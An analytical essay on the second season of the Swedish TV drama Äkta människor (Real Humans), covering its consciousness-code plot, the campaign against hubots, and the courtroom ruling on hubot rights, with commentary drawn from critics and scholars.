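# Äkta människor (Real Humans), season 2: the consciousness code, hubot rights and the end of the series

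## The series, its robots and where the second season begins

*Äkta människor* (Swedish for "real humans") is a science fiction drama set in a country much like present-day Sweden, where people buy humanlike robots called hubots to clean their homes, look after their parents and staff their factories. Lars Lundström created it for the public broadcaster Sveriges Television (SVT), which produced it with Matador Film. It ran for two seasons of ten one-hour episodes each. SVT aired the first from January to March 2012 and the second from 1 December 2013 to 2 February 2014.

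The second season premiered on 1 December 2013, not in October as some online summaries say. Nordisk Film & TV Fond, the Nordic film and television fund, gave the December date when it interviewed Lundström just before the broadcast, and the episode list in TheTVDB's *Äkta människor* (2011) shows the ten parts airing weekly from that day, including over Christmas and New Year.

Lundström and the producer Henrik Widman had started Matador Film in 2009, according to World Screen's *Nice Buys Matador Film*. Lundström wrote the first season alone. He and Alex Haridi invented the second season's storyline together, then Lundström wrote episodes 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10, including the courtroom ending, and Haridi wrote the other five. Harald Hamrell, whom the Einstein Forum describes as the conceptual director of the series, returned to direct the first four episodes, according to the fund, though some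 episode lists credit him with six. Kristina Humle, Christian Eklöw and Christopher Panov directed the rest. Lumiere, the database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, also lists Levan Akin, who worked only on the first season.

The series sold unusually widely abroad for a Swedish genre drama. The fund counted sales to nearly 50 territories by the end of 2013, and an Agence France-Presse report carried by Dawn in July 2014 gave a figure of more than 50 countries. In 2013 the series won the Prix Italia for best television drama, and Lundström won the screenwriting prize at the Seoul International Drama Awards. A British remake, *Humans*, followed in 2015.

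Lundström told Agence France-Presse that he had avoided reading or watching much science fiction because he feared its influence. His team interviewed a robotics researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, but could use none of the material because real robots were so far behind the ones in the scripts. "We only had our fantasy", he said. The agency's report also describes his plots as metaphors for prejudice, immigration and slavery more than as stories about technology. The rules for how hubots think and feel therefore serve the drama, and they change when the story requires it.

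### Hubots as products

Salomonsson Agency, which represents Lundström, gives the official premise of *Äkta människor* as a "parallel present" in which artificial servants, called hubots, have become so lifelike that they can often stand in for people. The legal questions it lists are who is responsible for what a hubot does, whether hubots have rights of some kind, and whether anyone should pay them for their work. At the start of the series, nobody in this Sweden has settled these questions, and hubots are in practice household appliances.

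Hubots do factory work, housekeeping, childcare, eldercare and sex work (DeFalco, 2020, *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*). Families choose a model to suit the job, much as they would choose a car. The human families on screen are middle-class or working-class, and all of them can afford a hubot (Hellstrand, Koistinen and Orning, 2019, *Real Humans?*). Each model exists in many identical copies, so most of the actors who play hubots also appear in the background as other units of the same model.

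An ordinary hubot recognises and obeys its owner, and it learns by watching people. It charges from a normal wall socket through a cord under its left arm, and falls into something like sleep while charging. The power button is under the same arm. A data port in the neck or lower back lets a technician or a thief change the software, so a dealer who steals a hubot can reprogram it to recognise him as its owner.

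When a hubot wears out, its owner has it scrapped. At the start of the first season, Odi, the outdated hubot of an elderly widower named Lennart, breaks down in a supermarket, and Lennart's family replaces him with Vera, a matronly model designed for geriatric care. Lennart cannot bring himself to hand Odi over for recycling and hides him in the basement. DeFalco points out the odd morality of a society that accepts nearly any use of a hubot, including sex in many quarters, but treats emotional attachment to one as shameful. People who take hubots as lovers are called "hubbies", a derogatory term.

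Hubots are easy to recognise. Hellstrand and colleagues describe their overly vivid eyes, wig-like hair, flawless skin and slightly slow, almost sleepwalking movements. The effect came mostly from acting, and the production hired mime artists to train the cast. Lisette Pagler, who plays the hubot Mimi, told Agence France-Presse that it was tiring to suppress every human tic. She couldn't scratch or make quick gestures, and had to be constantly aware of each blink. She also had to avoid playing a line so mechanically that it went dead, or so warmly that nobody believed in the robot. Hellstrand and colleagues note that the free hubots gradually lose this drugged manner as they begin to make their own decisions. Viewers' sense of which hubots have an inner life therefore depends largely on physical details of the acting, such as how often an actor blinks.

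### The Asimov protocols and the free hubots

Every hubot leaves the factory with built-in restrictions called the Asimov protocols. They are named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being and require it to obey people and protect its own existence. In *Äkta människor* the ban on harm matters most, because it allows a family to leave a very strong machine alone with a child.

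The protocols are software, so anyone with the skill can remove them. Doing so is a crime, and a small, poorly funded police unit, E-HURB, pursues hubot offences. Illegal modifiers, or "home-brewers", still supply customers who want bodyguards that can fight and lovers with fewer inhibitions. Before the second season, Lundström told Nordisk Film & TV Fond that Asimov's rules still held "for hubots acquired by humans", which leaves out the handful of hubots that nobody owns.

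These are the free hubots, who call themselves David's children after the inventor David Eischer. Eischer wrote a program, the Eischer code, that gives a hubot feelings, wishes and free will. Majsa, in *What Actually Is a Real Human?*, explains that ordinary hubots do whatever their owners wish, while Eischer designed his to have a will of their own. Hellstrand and colleagues describe the rogue group as having hacked themselves, but in the plot this was Eischer's work. The first season builds towards the revelation that the free hubots are something close to copies of people Eischer loved, according to Theme Ontology's *Real Humans collection*, a catalogue of the themes in each episode.

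Freedom in this sense includes the freedom to kill. In the first episode, Niska, who leads the group when its human leader is away, murders an elderly couple so that they cannot report what they have seen. Others in the group want only a religion or a husband.

Removing a hubot's protocols is different from giving it the Eischer code, though the distinction is less clear with Rick, a personal-trainer hubot who belongs to a woman named Therese. A modifier removes his Asimov restrictions and enhances his sexual functions, which should not give him a mind of his own. Yet Wadbled (2017), in *Le fantasme robotique du couple idéal*, an essay on the first season's love stories, points to scenes in which Rick sulks after Therese has switched him off and goes out alone without asking her. Therese cannot stand this. She chose Rick because he fitted her wishes exactly, and Wadbled reads her irritation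 as proof that she never saw him as a partner with wishes of his own. The scripts do not address whether Rick feels slighted or only behaves as if he does.

### The Engmans, the hubots and their enemies

Most of the story follows one suburban family. Inger Engman, Lennart's daughter, is a lawyer with a husband, Hans, and three children, of whom the two eldest matter most in the second season. When Hans buys Vera, the dealer includes a second hubot for free. She looks like a young East Asian woman, and the family names her Anita. Inger at first has doubts about having her, but later insists that the household treat her as one of the family.

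Anita is really Mimi, one of the free hubots. Thieves captured her, and a black-market programmer gave her a new, docile personality before her sale. When Inger's elder daughter Matilda explores Anita's software, she finds an unknown second system and switches it on, and Mimi comes back with her memories intact. Hellstrand and colleagues describe another program, with a different identity, running underneath. This fits the plot better than Wadbled's description of the reprogramming as the removal of her feelings and consciousness.

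Inger's teenage son Tobias falls in love with the hubot while she is still Anita. Hallqvist (2021), in *I Try to Tell Myself That It's a Machine*, traces his attraction through both seasons and translates some of the dialogue. Tobias tells a therapist that reminding himself she is a machine only makes things worse. He comes to describe himself as transhumansexual, the story's word for a person attracted only to hubots, and compares it to being left- or right-handed. His father suggests that it may pass.

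Inger's position shifts more slowly. In the first season she represents Therese and her friend Pilar in a claim against a nightclub that turned away their hubot boyfriends. Wadbled notes that she carefully limits the case to the women's right to go out with whomever they like, and makes no claim for the hubots. The women drop the suit when they learn that the other side will have both hubots inspected for illegal modifications. By the end of the second season Inger is arguing in court for hubots themselves.

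Two more free hubots have large parts. Bea has lived as a human for years, working as an E-HURB detective while posing as an activist against hubots. She believes hubots will one day rule the world, and she wants the Eischer code to bring that about. Flash instead longs for a home, a husband and a baby, and at the end of the first season she leaves the others to pass as human. In the second season she goes by Florentine.

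Hellstrand and colleagues single out Roger, the Engmans' neighbour, as the character who represents the fear of being replaced by hubots. Hubots take every job at his workplace except management, and his partner Therese prefers the company of the hubot Rick to his. After Roger hits Therese, she leaves with Rick and her son Kevin, and Roger drifts into the violent fringe of the Real Humans movement, a political campaign against hubots. Kevin hates living with Rick and also joins the movement, through its youth wing. Therese eventually sells Rick in the hope of winning Kevin back.

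The buyer is Silas, a thief and illegal hubot modifier who also kidnapped Mimi. His business partner Jonas ran Hubot Market, the shop where the Engmans got her. Roger and another activist blow up the shop, and Jonas survives with terrible burns. Because of the burns, he wants to move from his own body into a hubot's, and this motivates everything he does in the second season.

### The end of season 1

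The last episodes of the first season center on Leo, David Eischer's son and the leader of the free hubots. Leo nearly drowned as a boy, and his father saved him with hubot implants against the doctors' wishes, making him part human and part machine. To keep the Eischer code from falling into the wrong hands, David left its final sequence out of every stored copy and kept it only as sound in the organic part of Leo's brain. State intelligence agents find out what Leo is, lock him up and demand the sequence. He escapes, badly weakened, and hides with Mimi in a railway tunnel, where he begs her to help him die. Bea, who has meanwhile shot Niska through the head, reaches Leo and asks him to whisper the last part of the code to her. She then shoots him dead, possibly because he wanted to die; the audience does not learn whether he told her anything. When an agent confronts her, she throws down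 the hard drive that holds the main part of the code as a distraction, and they fire at each other. The agent dies and Bea is damaged. The drive looks beyond repair, and she abandons it. One other copy exists, on a USB stick shaped like a small robot, which Bea had earlier given to her unsuspecting police partner, Ove, as a birthday present.

### Lundström's plans and the opening situation

In the interview with the film fund, Lundström said that hubots were "kind of old news now" and that a second season had to go further into their world. He described the season as "darker, a bit more violent but it's also funny". The hunt for the code would become more ruthless, and humans would try to move their own consciousness into machines. His example of the new tone was Hub Battle Land, a kind of amusement park where customers shoot at hubots with paintballs. He called it quite an uncomfortable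 place. Hellstrand and colleagues write that people go there to hunt and kill hubots for fun.

By then he also knew more about his audience. In Sweden the first season had drawn much younger viewers than SVT's dramas usually did, and he thought its audience was among the most male of any SVT drama, probably because of the genre. In France, where Arte showed it, viewers had liked its philosophical side. He promised French viewers an ending that would press the question of whether a machine could count as human and live in society as a normal citizen. An article in a Japanese magazine on artificial intelligence had also worried him. He said that no precise criteria define a human being, and that if someone wrote them down, it would become possible to make humans "in a legal way", which he found very dangerous. A third season was already in development, but SVT never made it.

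The second season begins six months after Leo's death. A government official tells Inger that the Eischer code does not exist, and she gives in and accepts the sanitised version of how Leo died. Mimi is living with the Engmans. Florentine has begun seeing a man named Douglas, who comes from a family of lawyers. Silas, just released from prison, joins Jonas at Hub Battle Land, where Jonas has a basement laboratory, a new hubot built to look like him, and the damaged hard drive from the tunnel. Roger, who is out of work, sees their advertisement for staff. Bea has lain inactive on the railway line for those six months. Two maintenance workers find her and switch her on, and she kills them both. By then the incomplete code is already on the internet, because Tobias has accidentally opened a copy.

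## How the consciousness code works and what its escape does

The file Tobias opens is the Eischer code without its last part. On the internet it acts as a virus that makes hubots malfunction, sometimes violently, but it does not make any of them conscious. Bea and Jonas spend the second season trying to get a complete version. Two of the Engman children also experiment with the code, with little idea of what it will do.

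### What the code adds to a hubot

A standard hubot has one emotion at a time. Eischer's program lets a hubot have several at once and balances them, so it can be both fond of someone and afraid of them. In the story, this also brings free will. The link makes sense, because a hubot that feels both a wish and a fear has to choose between them.

The code does not give a hubot much understanding of people. In the first season, Niska suggests to Bea that they swap places in seducing Roger, or do it together. Theme Ontology takes this as a sign of how little Niska understands human psychology.

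Descriptions of the code are imprecise. One episode summary calls it the code that makes machines human, and Epguides' *Äkta Människor - Season 2*, an online episode guide, calls it the code that will free the hubots. Theme Ontology's *The Code story*, on the first season's finale, says it could "turn Hubots human (or something along those lines)". Becoming human and becoming free are different, since a hubot could refuse orders without feeling anything, or have feelings and still obey. The series treats emotion, free will and consciousness as things a hubot gains together from a single program.

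The roboticist Raja Chatila did not accept that a program could do this. In *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)*, an article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, he said he could program a machine to smile, or to say "ouch" when he bumped into it. People would see emotions there, but the machine's actions would still be the results of calculation. Even a machine with plans and initiative, whose behaviour looked conscious from outside, would not convince him. His smiling machine is a weak comparison for the free hubots, since Eischer's program is supposed to produce wishes that nobody wrote into it. His point about behaviour is harder to answer, because the characters and viewers judge the hubots mostly by how they behave. Chatila also admitted that nobody can define consciousness in human beings, which makes it difficult to say what further evidence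 a hubot could offer.

A flashback shows David having his own consciousness transferred into a hubot body, and Theme Ontology concludes that the free hubots at the centre of the series all began as real humans. They therefore have both Eischer's program and a human personality, and it is hard to know which made them what they are. Max, a handyman hubot whom Leo had partly freed from his programming, comes closest to showing the code's effect on an ordinary machine, but the bomb at Hubot Market destroyed him in the first season. Bea's plan, however, depends on the code working on any hubot.

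### The missing segment and the virus

By the start of the season, Jonas has recovered some of the data on the damaged hard drive, and he asks Silas to help him reconstruct the rest. The main part of the code is also on the USB stick that Bea gave to Ove, and the version that Tobias let loose presumably came from that stick.

Only Leo had the last segment, and he is dead. In the first episode Bea comes to Mimi's room at night and asks her for it, so Leo probably never whispered it to Bea before she shot him. Mimi has the segment but says she doesn't. The segment everyone needs is therefore in the same house as Tobias and Matilda, who are studying the code on the USB stick by the fifth episode.

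The missing segment was David's safeguard against theft, but he seems not to have considered what would happen if somebody ran the program without it. The incomplete code still enters a hubot's system and disrupts it, without replacing it with anything that works. Inger sees a hubot malfunction violently because of this on the train home from her meeting with the government official. Epguides compares the outbreak to a pandemic and describes infected hubots as uncontrollable and dangerous. Mimi is worried and asks Tobias to test her, but she is not infected at that stage.

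Infected and free hubots can both be deadly, but for different reasons. Bea, a free hubot, goes to Ove's home to look for the stick. When his wife recognises her, Bea kills the wife and the couple's son so that they cannot identify her. The infected hubot on the train has no motive that anyone can find.

### Bea and Jonas look for the inventor

After Mimi's denial, Bea makes her repeat a series of phrases. The phrases apparently switch on something called "affirmative pursuit", and Mimi stops resisting the idea that hubots will one day rule the world. Oddly, although Mimi has free will and can want things that nobody programmed her to want, someone who knows the right words can change what she wants.

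Bea then searches for a hubot clone of David, who wrote the code and is now dead. In Theme Ontology's *Episode 2 story*, she tries to find it through his elderly mother, who has dementia, and takes refuge in the mother's house. The mother's hubot maid, Cloette, joins the search. In the third episode Bea struggles to open a safe belonging to Greta, who is apparently the mother. In the fifth, Bea and Cloette find the clone, but its brain is missing. The clone was evidently in David's grave, since Theme Ontology describes Bea trying to extract an android brain from his newly exhumed corpse.

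Jonas gets to it first. His mother, Niska Boberg, is a recluse who hates technology and once knew David. The hubot Niska shares her name, which suggests that the hubot was a copy of her. Jonas has hated his mother since she abandoned him when he was seven. According to Theme Ontology's *Episode 6 story*, he contacts her again only to get David's brain. He soon has both the brain and the body, switches the clone on in the seventh episode and tries to get the code out of him.

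This goes less well than Jonas had hoped. He has to bring in Bea, who has plans of her own. David's clone looks for a way to rescue her while working on the code with Jonas. By the eighth episode Jonas has realised that the code is out in the world somewhere, and he sends Silas to find it. The clone, though a copy of the inventor, apparently cannot or will not rebuild the program quickly. In the ninth episode, after Bea tells Jonas something, he begins to distrust the clone.

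Before the premiere, Lundström told Nordisk Film & TV Fond that Jonas dreams of cloning himself as "a beautiful free hubot". In the second episode, Jonas says that he looks like a freak and that no woman would have sex with him unless he paid her. To clone himself, he needs to copy his mind into the hubot he has bought. He also needs the Eischer code, because without it the new Jonas might be as obedient as any other hubot.

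Jonas runs out of patience before he has everything he needs. In Theme Ontology's *Episode 9 story*, he orders Silas to fetch him a marängsviss, a Swedish dessert of meringue, ice cream and chocolate sauce, and then to shoot him in the back. Silas obeys, but the transfer fails and Jonas dies.

Jonas might not have survived even if the machinery had worked. Copying a mind digitally leaves the original where it was. If his clone had woken up while he was still alive, there would have been two of them, and the burned Jonas would have been no better off. Killing the original would have left only one Jonas, but it would not have moved him into the clone.

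### Lennart's clone

The Engmans face the same problem without seeking it. In the first season, a hospital tells Lennart that his insurance includes a digital copy of his personality, which can be installed in a hubot if he dies. He later dies after a heart attack. In the second episode of season 2, his clone arrives at the house in an unexpected package. Hans and Inger argue over whether to switch it on, and the family does so in the third episode.

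The scan carried over some of Lennart's likes and dislikes. The clone is affectionate with Inger and the children and openly hostile to Hans and Vera. Theme Ontology calls him "uncannily different from the real article", though Lennart showed some of this behaviour himself. He used to slip out of the house to get away from Vera, who once gave him a sedative without his knowledge, according to CNRS Le Journal. The clone may just be expressing an old grievance less politely.

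Living with him is difficult. In Theme Ontology's *Episode 4 story*, Hans and Inger come into conflict over how Hans treats him. In the fifth episode, the family lets him look after Sofia, the youngest daughter, and he also goes haywire.

Tobias and Matilda then decide to try the Eischer code on the clone, and Matilda's colleague Betty loads it. The program is probably still incomplete. Matilda has noticed that a segment is missing and suspects that Mimi knows more than she admits, but neither Epguides nor Theme Ontology records Mimi handing over the segment. The siblings lose the clone. According to a synopsis on IMDb, hubot security officers find him raving in the street and take him away, and when Inger goes to the hubot centre to get him back, he isn't there.

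A complete code should have helped the grandfather's clone. If he runs on a standard hubot system, he can feel a lifetime's affections and resentments only one at a time, which would explain why he dotes on one member of the family and rages at another. Eischer's program would let these feelings temper each other, as they do in a person. What Betty loads does not do this, but it cannot be the only cause of his raving, because he had already broken down an episode earlier. The experiment is a nearly worthless test of the code because the clone was already faulty, the program was probably unfinished, and a virus was spreading.

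A working code would not have settled whether the clone is Lennart. He has Lennart's attachments, and Inger cares enough about him to go and fetch him. But a company that can install a scan in one hubot can install it in two, and both clones could not be the man who died. It makes more sense to call the clone a new individual who began from a record of Lennart. Eischer's code would have given him wishes of his own, which would have made him less like Lennart.

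He is no less of a mind for being a copy. Hallqvist notes that Mimi turns out during the trial to have a digitally cloned human brain. Her feelings for Tobias are her own, whatever the woman she came from felt.

### Hubots that change without the code

Vera has no known human original, and nobody gives her the Eischer code. Hans gets rid of her in the fifth episode, essentially as scrap, and she ends up as a target at Hub Battle Land. There she clings to a baby doll as if it were her child. Theme Ontology's *Episode 5 story* lists this under post-traumatic stress. Her makers built her to attend to somebody, so it could also be a care routine that continues after she has lost everyone she was looking after.

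Odi is just as hard to interpret. After losing Lennart he works as a sex hubot and then as the receptionist at Hub Battle Land, and he does nearly every job badly. He was already an outdated model with faults when the series began, and by the ninth episode his battery is so worn out that he has to stay plugged into the wall, so a breakdown explains most of what he does. Hellstrand and colleagues also see a kind of resistance in his failures, a refusal to be merely programmable. They think these failings made possible his companionship with Lennart, which a breakdown alone does not account for.

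All hubots learn by watching people, so experience is bound to change how they behave. Vera's doll raises the question of whether experience can also give an ordinary hubot feelings, but does not settle it. Rick taking up arms at Hub Battle Land does not settle it either, because Leo had altered Rick's software.

There is less doubt that experience changes more than habits in the free hubots. Gordon turned to Christianity in the first season. In the fourth episode of the second, the pastor Åsa assures him that God can forgive him if he has broken the fifth commandment, the ban on killing in the Lutheran numbering. Bea then tries to influence him, he seeks guidance and is snubbed, and he declares that he might hate God. He loses his faith without being reprogrammed, through bad company and disappointment, much as a person might.

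### Mimi's illness and the fate of the code

Mimi catches the virus even though she has a human original, the Eischer code and about a year of family life behind her. She seems to catch it at her new job at Inger's law firm. According to the IMDb synopsis, she downloads an app for the job, and her body then starts to behave strangely. By the eighth episode she is so ill that Hans has to take her for help to Einar, a hubot expert whose circle of enthusiasts Tobias has joined. In the ninth she has to put herself into what Theme Ontology calls the hubot equivalent of a coma. She is still ill when she gives evidence in the last episode.

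Mimi's symptoms come from broken software damaging her. They cannot be the first signs of her becoming conscious, because she already had feelings and a will before she caught the virus. If she still holds the last segment of the code, that segment could be lost with her.

In the final episode, Inger tells Hans about the code their children had in the house. According to Simkl's *Real Humans season 2 episode 10 Recap and FAQ*, an unsigned summary, she says that David Eischer created the code, that it could have given hubots consciousness, and that it "has been destroyed". Neither Epguides nor Theme Ontology's *Episode 10 story* mentions any destruction, and in both, Bea draws Roger into the search for the code in that episode. Bea may not know that it is gone.

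Even if Inger is telling the truth, she can vouch only for the copy her children had. The unfinished version has been loose on the internet all season, Jonas recovered part of another from the hard drive, and Mimi still runs the full program.

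## The political conflict and the trial over hubot rights

While Bea and Jonas search for the code in secret, other people argue openly about how to treat hubots. Some join a movement that wants to destroy them, and others work, live or sleep with them. At Hub Battle Land, the hubots take up weapons. The conflict peaks in the last episode, when a court has to decide whether Florentine can inherit from her husband and keep a child.

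### The Real Humans movement and its opponents

Hellstrand and colleagues describe Real Humans as a political party with an extremist wing. They compare it to Nordic nationalist parties such as the Sweden Democrats and the Finns Party (formerly the True Finns), and they compare the movement's attacks on hubots to attacks on refugee centres. The comparison fits the movement's rhetoric and its appeal to people like Roger, who blames hubots for the loss of his job and his partner. It fits less well with the danger hubots pose, because Bea wants hubots to rule the world and free hubots have killed people to protect their secret. Eva, who now works for the movement, has faced that danger herself. She is married to Åsa, the pastor who hid the free hubots in the first season, and Niska threatened to kill Eva when she tried to call the police.

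The youth wing recruits Kevin in the first episode, and he goes to a meeting full of hateful talk about hubots. He already hated living with Rick, and he is attracted to a girl in the group. By the fourth episode the youth wing is campaigning for public support, and in that episode its members storm a party of humans and hubots with baseball bats. Before the police arrive, they beat one hubot to "a blue mess", as Theme Ontology puts it (hubots contain a blue fluid). According to BingeBase's *Real Humans Season 2*, an online episode guide, Tobias and Matilda have taken Mimi to an event called Transhuman Fest. This is probably the same party, since Hans later has to collect the two of them from the police station.

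Theme Ontology likens the attack to a lynching. In law it may only be damage to somebody's property.

Kevin then goes to the movement's youth camp, where people talk about destroying every hubot. His mother, Therese, wants to move to the Netherlands, which is more tolerant of people who love hubots. She visits the camp to persuade him to come with her. He is still with the movement in the last episode.

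Most people on the other side, whom the episode guides call transhumans, have personal reasons for being there. Tobias loves Mimi, and Einar's circle of enthusiasts gives him company. Inger's law firm goes further than any of them by hiring Mimi as a full employee with the same rights as her human colleagues, some of whom object. But the firm cannot give her the right to inherit or to have custody of a child.

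### Hub Battle Land and Rick's revolt

Jonas opens Hub Battle Land to customers in the second episode, and Roger gets a job there. In the fifth episode his employers send him to pick up a hubot, and he has an unhappy reunion, apparently with Rick, who wants revenge for the way Roger treated Therese.

Rick's revolt starts as loyalty to a woman who sold him and becomes a cause of its own. In the sixth episode he gets hold of a real gun. An ordinary hubot could not use it on a person, but Leo removed Rick's Asimov restrictions in the first season. In the eighth episode Rick calls himself the leader of a revolution, and in the ninth he says that he only understood who he was, and what his purpose was, when he came to Hub Battle Land.

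The Real Humans are outraged that the trial might give Florentine some human rights, and one of the youths suggests a hubot "holocaust". Kevin and several others go to Hub Battle Land to destroy the hubots there, but Rick is ready for them. According to Theme Ontology, Kevin must choose between running away, which would leave his girlfriend to hang, and being shot in the head with a nail gun. Roger rescues them before he has to decide. Kevin, who has found out that Roger has a hubot lover, spits in his face. The violence then grows into a standoff with the police, according to Simkl.

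Roger changes more than anyone else in the conflict over hubots. He helped blow up Hubot Market, but he now has a hubot lover, and his stepson Kevin despises him for it. Roger's change began at home rather than with any argument about rights, and Kevin's hatred of hubots began at home too.

### Florentine, Douglas and the child

Florentine tells Mimi that her one ambition is to live as a human. She courts Douglas without telling him she is a hubot. In the second episode, she has dinner with him and his father, Claes, and she accidentally reveals the truth at the end of the episode. Douglas has trouble accepting it, but by the fourth episode they are engaged. He confides that doctors have found a weak vein in his neck that could burst at any time. They marry in the fifth episode.

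They then apply to adopt a child and learn they will have to wait three years. Florentine instead takes a baby from a hotel room. Douglas cannot accept what she has done, but she refuses to give the baby up. Gordon, the free hubot who lost his faith earlier in the season, breaks into their house to free her from Douglas. By the next episode Douglas has been murdered, and the order of events suggests that Gordon killed him. Florentine sits before her husband's ashes and photograph and asks whether she will always feel this emptiness.

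A secret comes out at the reading of Douglas's will, presumably that his widow, Florentine, is a hubot. In Theme Ontology's *Episode 8 story*, the characters then argue over whether a robot can love, inherit or raise a child. The trial makes all three questions depend on what kind of being she is, though a court could answer them separately. Companies own property without feeling anything, so Florentine would not need an inner life to inherit. She would need to be safe and attentive to raise a child, and only love would require her to feel something.

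A woman named Petra, probably Douglas's ex-wife, goes to the police and to the Real Humans to ruin Florentine. Claes, who owns the firm where Inger works, sides with his daughter-in-law against the people who want to disinherit her and take away the baby, Maryanne. In the ninth episode, he and Inger prepare the case, which will clearly set a precedent for whether hubots have the same rights as humans.

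Florentine's custody claim would be weak even if she were human, because Maryanne was stolen from a hotel room as a baby. A human woman who took a baby this way would have no right to keep her and would probably go to prison. Legal personhood would allow Florentine to ask for custody, but it would also make her answerable for the kidnapping.

### The evidence

A father named Conny tells the court in tears that a babysitter hubot broke his son's neck some years earlier. Inger points out that there is no evidence the hubot did it. Even if it did, his testimony bears on whether hubots are safe with children, not whether they can be legal persons, since a human who kills a child is still a legal person. It is also odd to use the death against Florentine's claim, because blaming the hubot like a murderer, rather than blaming its maker or owner, already treats it as somebody.

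An expert warns that hubots will be superior to people and outcompete them. When Inger hopes that the two can cooperate, the expert replies, "Have you tried to cooperate with an idiot?" This is the most serious objection at the trial, and it applies even if hubots have minds. A being that does not age could keep inherited property forever, and one whose mind can be copied could turn a single legal person into many. Viewers also know that Bea is planning just what the expert fears. But the warning is about the consequences of giving hubots rights. It doesn't address whether Florentine and Mimi are the kind of beings that should have them, and if anything it implies that they have very capable minds.

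Another witness, Carl Liljensten, is completely paralysed. He sits in a mobile life-support unit and speaks through a synthesised voice. Carl is a legal person, so legal personhood cannot require a natural voice or a body that works without machinery.

Inger's side needs to show that Mimi differs from hubots sold in shops, so it calls Tobias. In Hallqvist's translation of the dialogue, a lawyer asks him what makes Mimi different, and he answers, "She loves me." The lawyer asks whether somebody could have programmed her to love him, and Tobias says no.

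He is not a neutral witness, since he loves her and his mother is one of the lawyers. He does have the unusual experience of living with two personalities in the same body, first the docile Anita and then Mimi. But he fell in love with her while she was still Anita. If he could fall in love with an ordinary household program, his confidence that he can recognise real love in a hubot is less convincing.

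Mimi testifies although she is still badly ill. According to Simkl, she tells the court that she is a clone and describes her emotions and experiences. While she is on the stand, Seong, the brother of the woman whose mind she carries, appears in the courtroom. The Engmans had already found signs, while Mimi was switched off, that she might be a copy of someone from Korea. The reunion is highly emotional, and the court sees a human being recognise her as family, which no hubot's testimony could provide.

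### The closing argument and the ruling

Inger argues that Florentine and Mimi look like humans, speak the same language and "come from the same place as humans". She ends by saying that hubots have feelings and dreams, create things and "make mistakes, just like us". She says this imperfection is what people mean when they call themselves human.

The judge grants legal status to "the individuals Florentine and Mimi, due to their unique nature" (Hallqvist's translation from the Swedish). They receive the same rights and responsibilities as humans, and the authorities will register them and treat them as citizens.

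The ruling does not give hubots equality, although some accounts of the ending say it does. The judge names two individuals and gives their unique nature as the reason, which if anything sets them apart from other hubots. Vera, Odi and Rick gain nothing from it, and the customers of Hub Battle Land are still allowed to shoot at hubots. The translated ruling does not mention Douglas's estate or Maryanne. Legal status lets Florentine claim both, but it does not make Maryanne, a stolen baby, her daughter.

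*Äkta människor (2012-2014) Real Humans*, a University of Sydney blog review, compares the trial with the one in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and argues that it tests whether the court can find justice amid prejudice. That describes the pressure from the Real Humans well. But a fair-minded judge could doubt that a hubot is a person, while nobody has reason to doubt that about the man the jury convicts in Harper Lee's novel, whose innocence is plain to the reader.

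### What the arguments would prove

Mimi's looks are the weakest of Inger's grounds, because every hubot looks human and other units of the same model have the same face. Jonas's burns also did not make him less of a person. Speech is slightly stronger evidence, because Mimi can understand questions and give an account of herself, but ordinary hubots also speak Swedish.

If the court could be sure that a hubot loves, that would be strong evidence of personhood, because a being that loves has something to lose and can be wronged. But a manufacturer would also build the outward signs of love into a companion hubot, and the court cannot tell from Tobias's word whether the love is real. Personhood does not require love in any case, since people who love nobody keep all their rights.

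Inger's appeal to mistakes is weak, because Odi and the hubots with the virus make mistakes constantly. A mistake shows something about a mind only if whoever made it was trying to do something else and cares about having failed. The appeal is also a poor answer to the expert, who fears that hubots will turn out better than people. The strongest argument in the closing speech is that hubots can feel, because a being that can suffer has interests whether or not it looks human or makes mistakes, but this is also the hardest claim to establish. The roboticist Raja Chatila, in CNRS Le Journal, opposes rights for robots altogether.

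### Mimi's human original

Mimi's case is easier to win, but less useful to other hubots, because she is found to carry a digitally cloned human brain. The judge only needs to believe that copying preserved a human being's memories and emotions, not that a programmer can create feelings from nothing. A factory-made hubot who developed wishes of its own would have no human original and no brother to appear in court.

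Inger's phrase about coming from the same place as humans is therefore true of very few hubots. The free hubots are near-copies of people David Eischer loved, so Bea and Gordon might be able to make the same argument. Neither Rick nor an ordinary hubot that had received the complete Eischer code could make it.

The judge does not explain what "unique nature" means. If it means human origin, the ruling covers digital copies of people but does not address minds that began as machines. If it means the capacity to feel and choose, any hubot who could show that capacity should be able to bring a case. A later court could read the ruling either way, but the narrower reading would be easier to defend because of Seong.

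### Hallqvist's study

Hallqvist, an ethnologist at Umeå University, argues in a 2021 study that Mimi wins acceptance by being made human. The study draws mainly on the second season and uses three themes to examine what the relationship between Tobias and Mimi implies about being human. Hallqvist watched each season once, transcribed dialogue, took notes on how the characters looked and sounded, and analysed the resulting 67 pages.

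The first is the idea that loving hubots is a failure of heterosexuality. When Matilda tells her colleague Betty that Tobias is transhumansexual, Betty wonders whether he is just having trouble attracting girls. The second is authenticity. Betty pretends to be a hubot and flirts with Tobias. He blushes, and she laughs and reveals the trick. He later insists he was not attracted to her and tells Matilda to stop setting him up with hubots, "Especially fake ones." Betty thinks a real transhumansexual would fall for a convincing hubot, while Tobias thinks he ought to be able to feel the difference.

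The third theme is legal subjectivity, meaning Mimi's standing as someone who holds rights. Hallqvist finds that the trial ties this standing to Mimi's love for a human man and to her humanlike, feminine body. Hallqvist borrows the term "cultural boomerang" from Hillevi Ganetz's work on wildlife films, which explain animals through human ideas about gender and sex, so that the animals' behaviour then seems to confirm that those ideas are natural. In the same way, the court accepts Mimi because she resembles a woman in love with a man, and its acceptance reinforces the belief that this is what a human being is like. If Mimi is human, Tobias may no longer count as transhumansexual, even though his feelings have not changed.

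Hallqvist also compares Mimi with Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017, and suggests that a womanlike body helped both of them. Two cases, one fictional and one possibly a publicity stunt, are not much evidence for that. The argument about Mimi is stronger, because Inger's speech relies on Mimi's resemblance to humans. But a humanlike body cannot have been enough for the judge, who left out all the other hubots with humanlike bodies. One researcher's reading of transcripts can show how the script presents the case for Mimi, but not whether viewers accepted her for the same reasons.

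A good defense of the court is that judges decide the cases in front of them, and this judge had two individuals to consider and no general test for consciousness. People also ordinarily rely on resemblance to judge that others have minds, since nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly. The judge grants Mimi a new legal identity and orders the authorities to register her, rather than simply declaring her to be the Korean woman she came from, who already had one.

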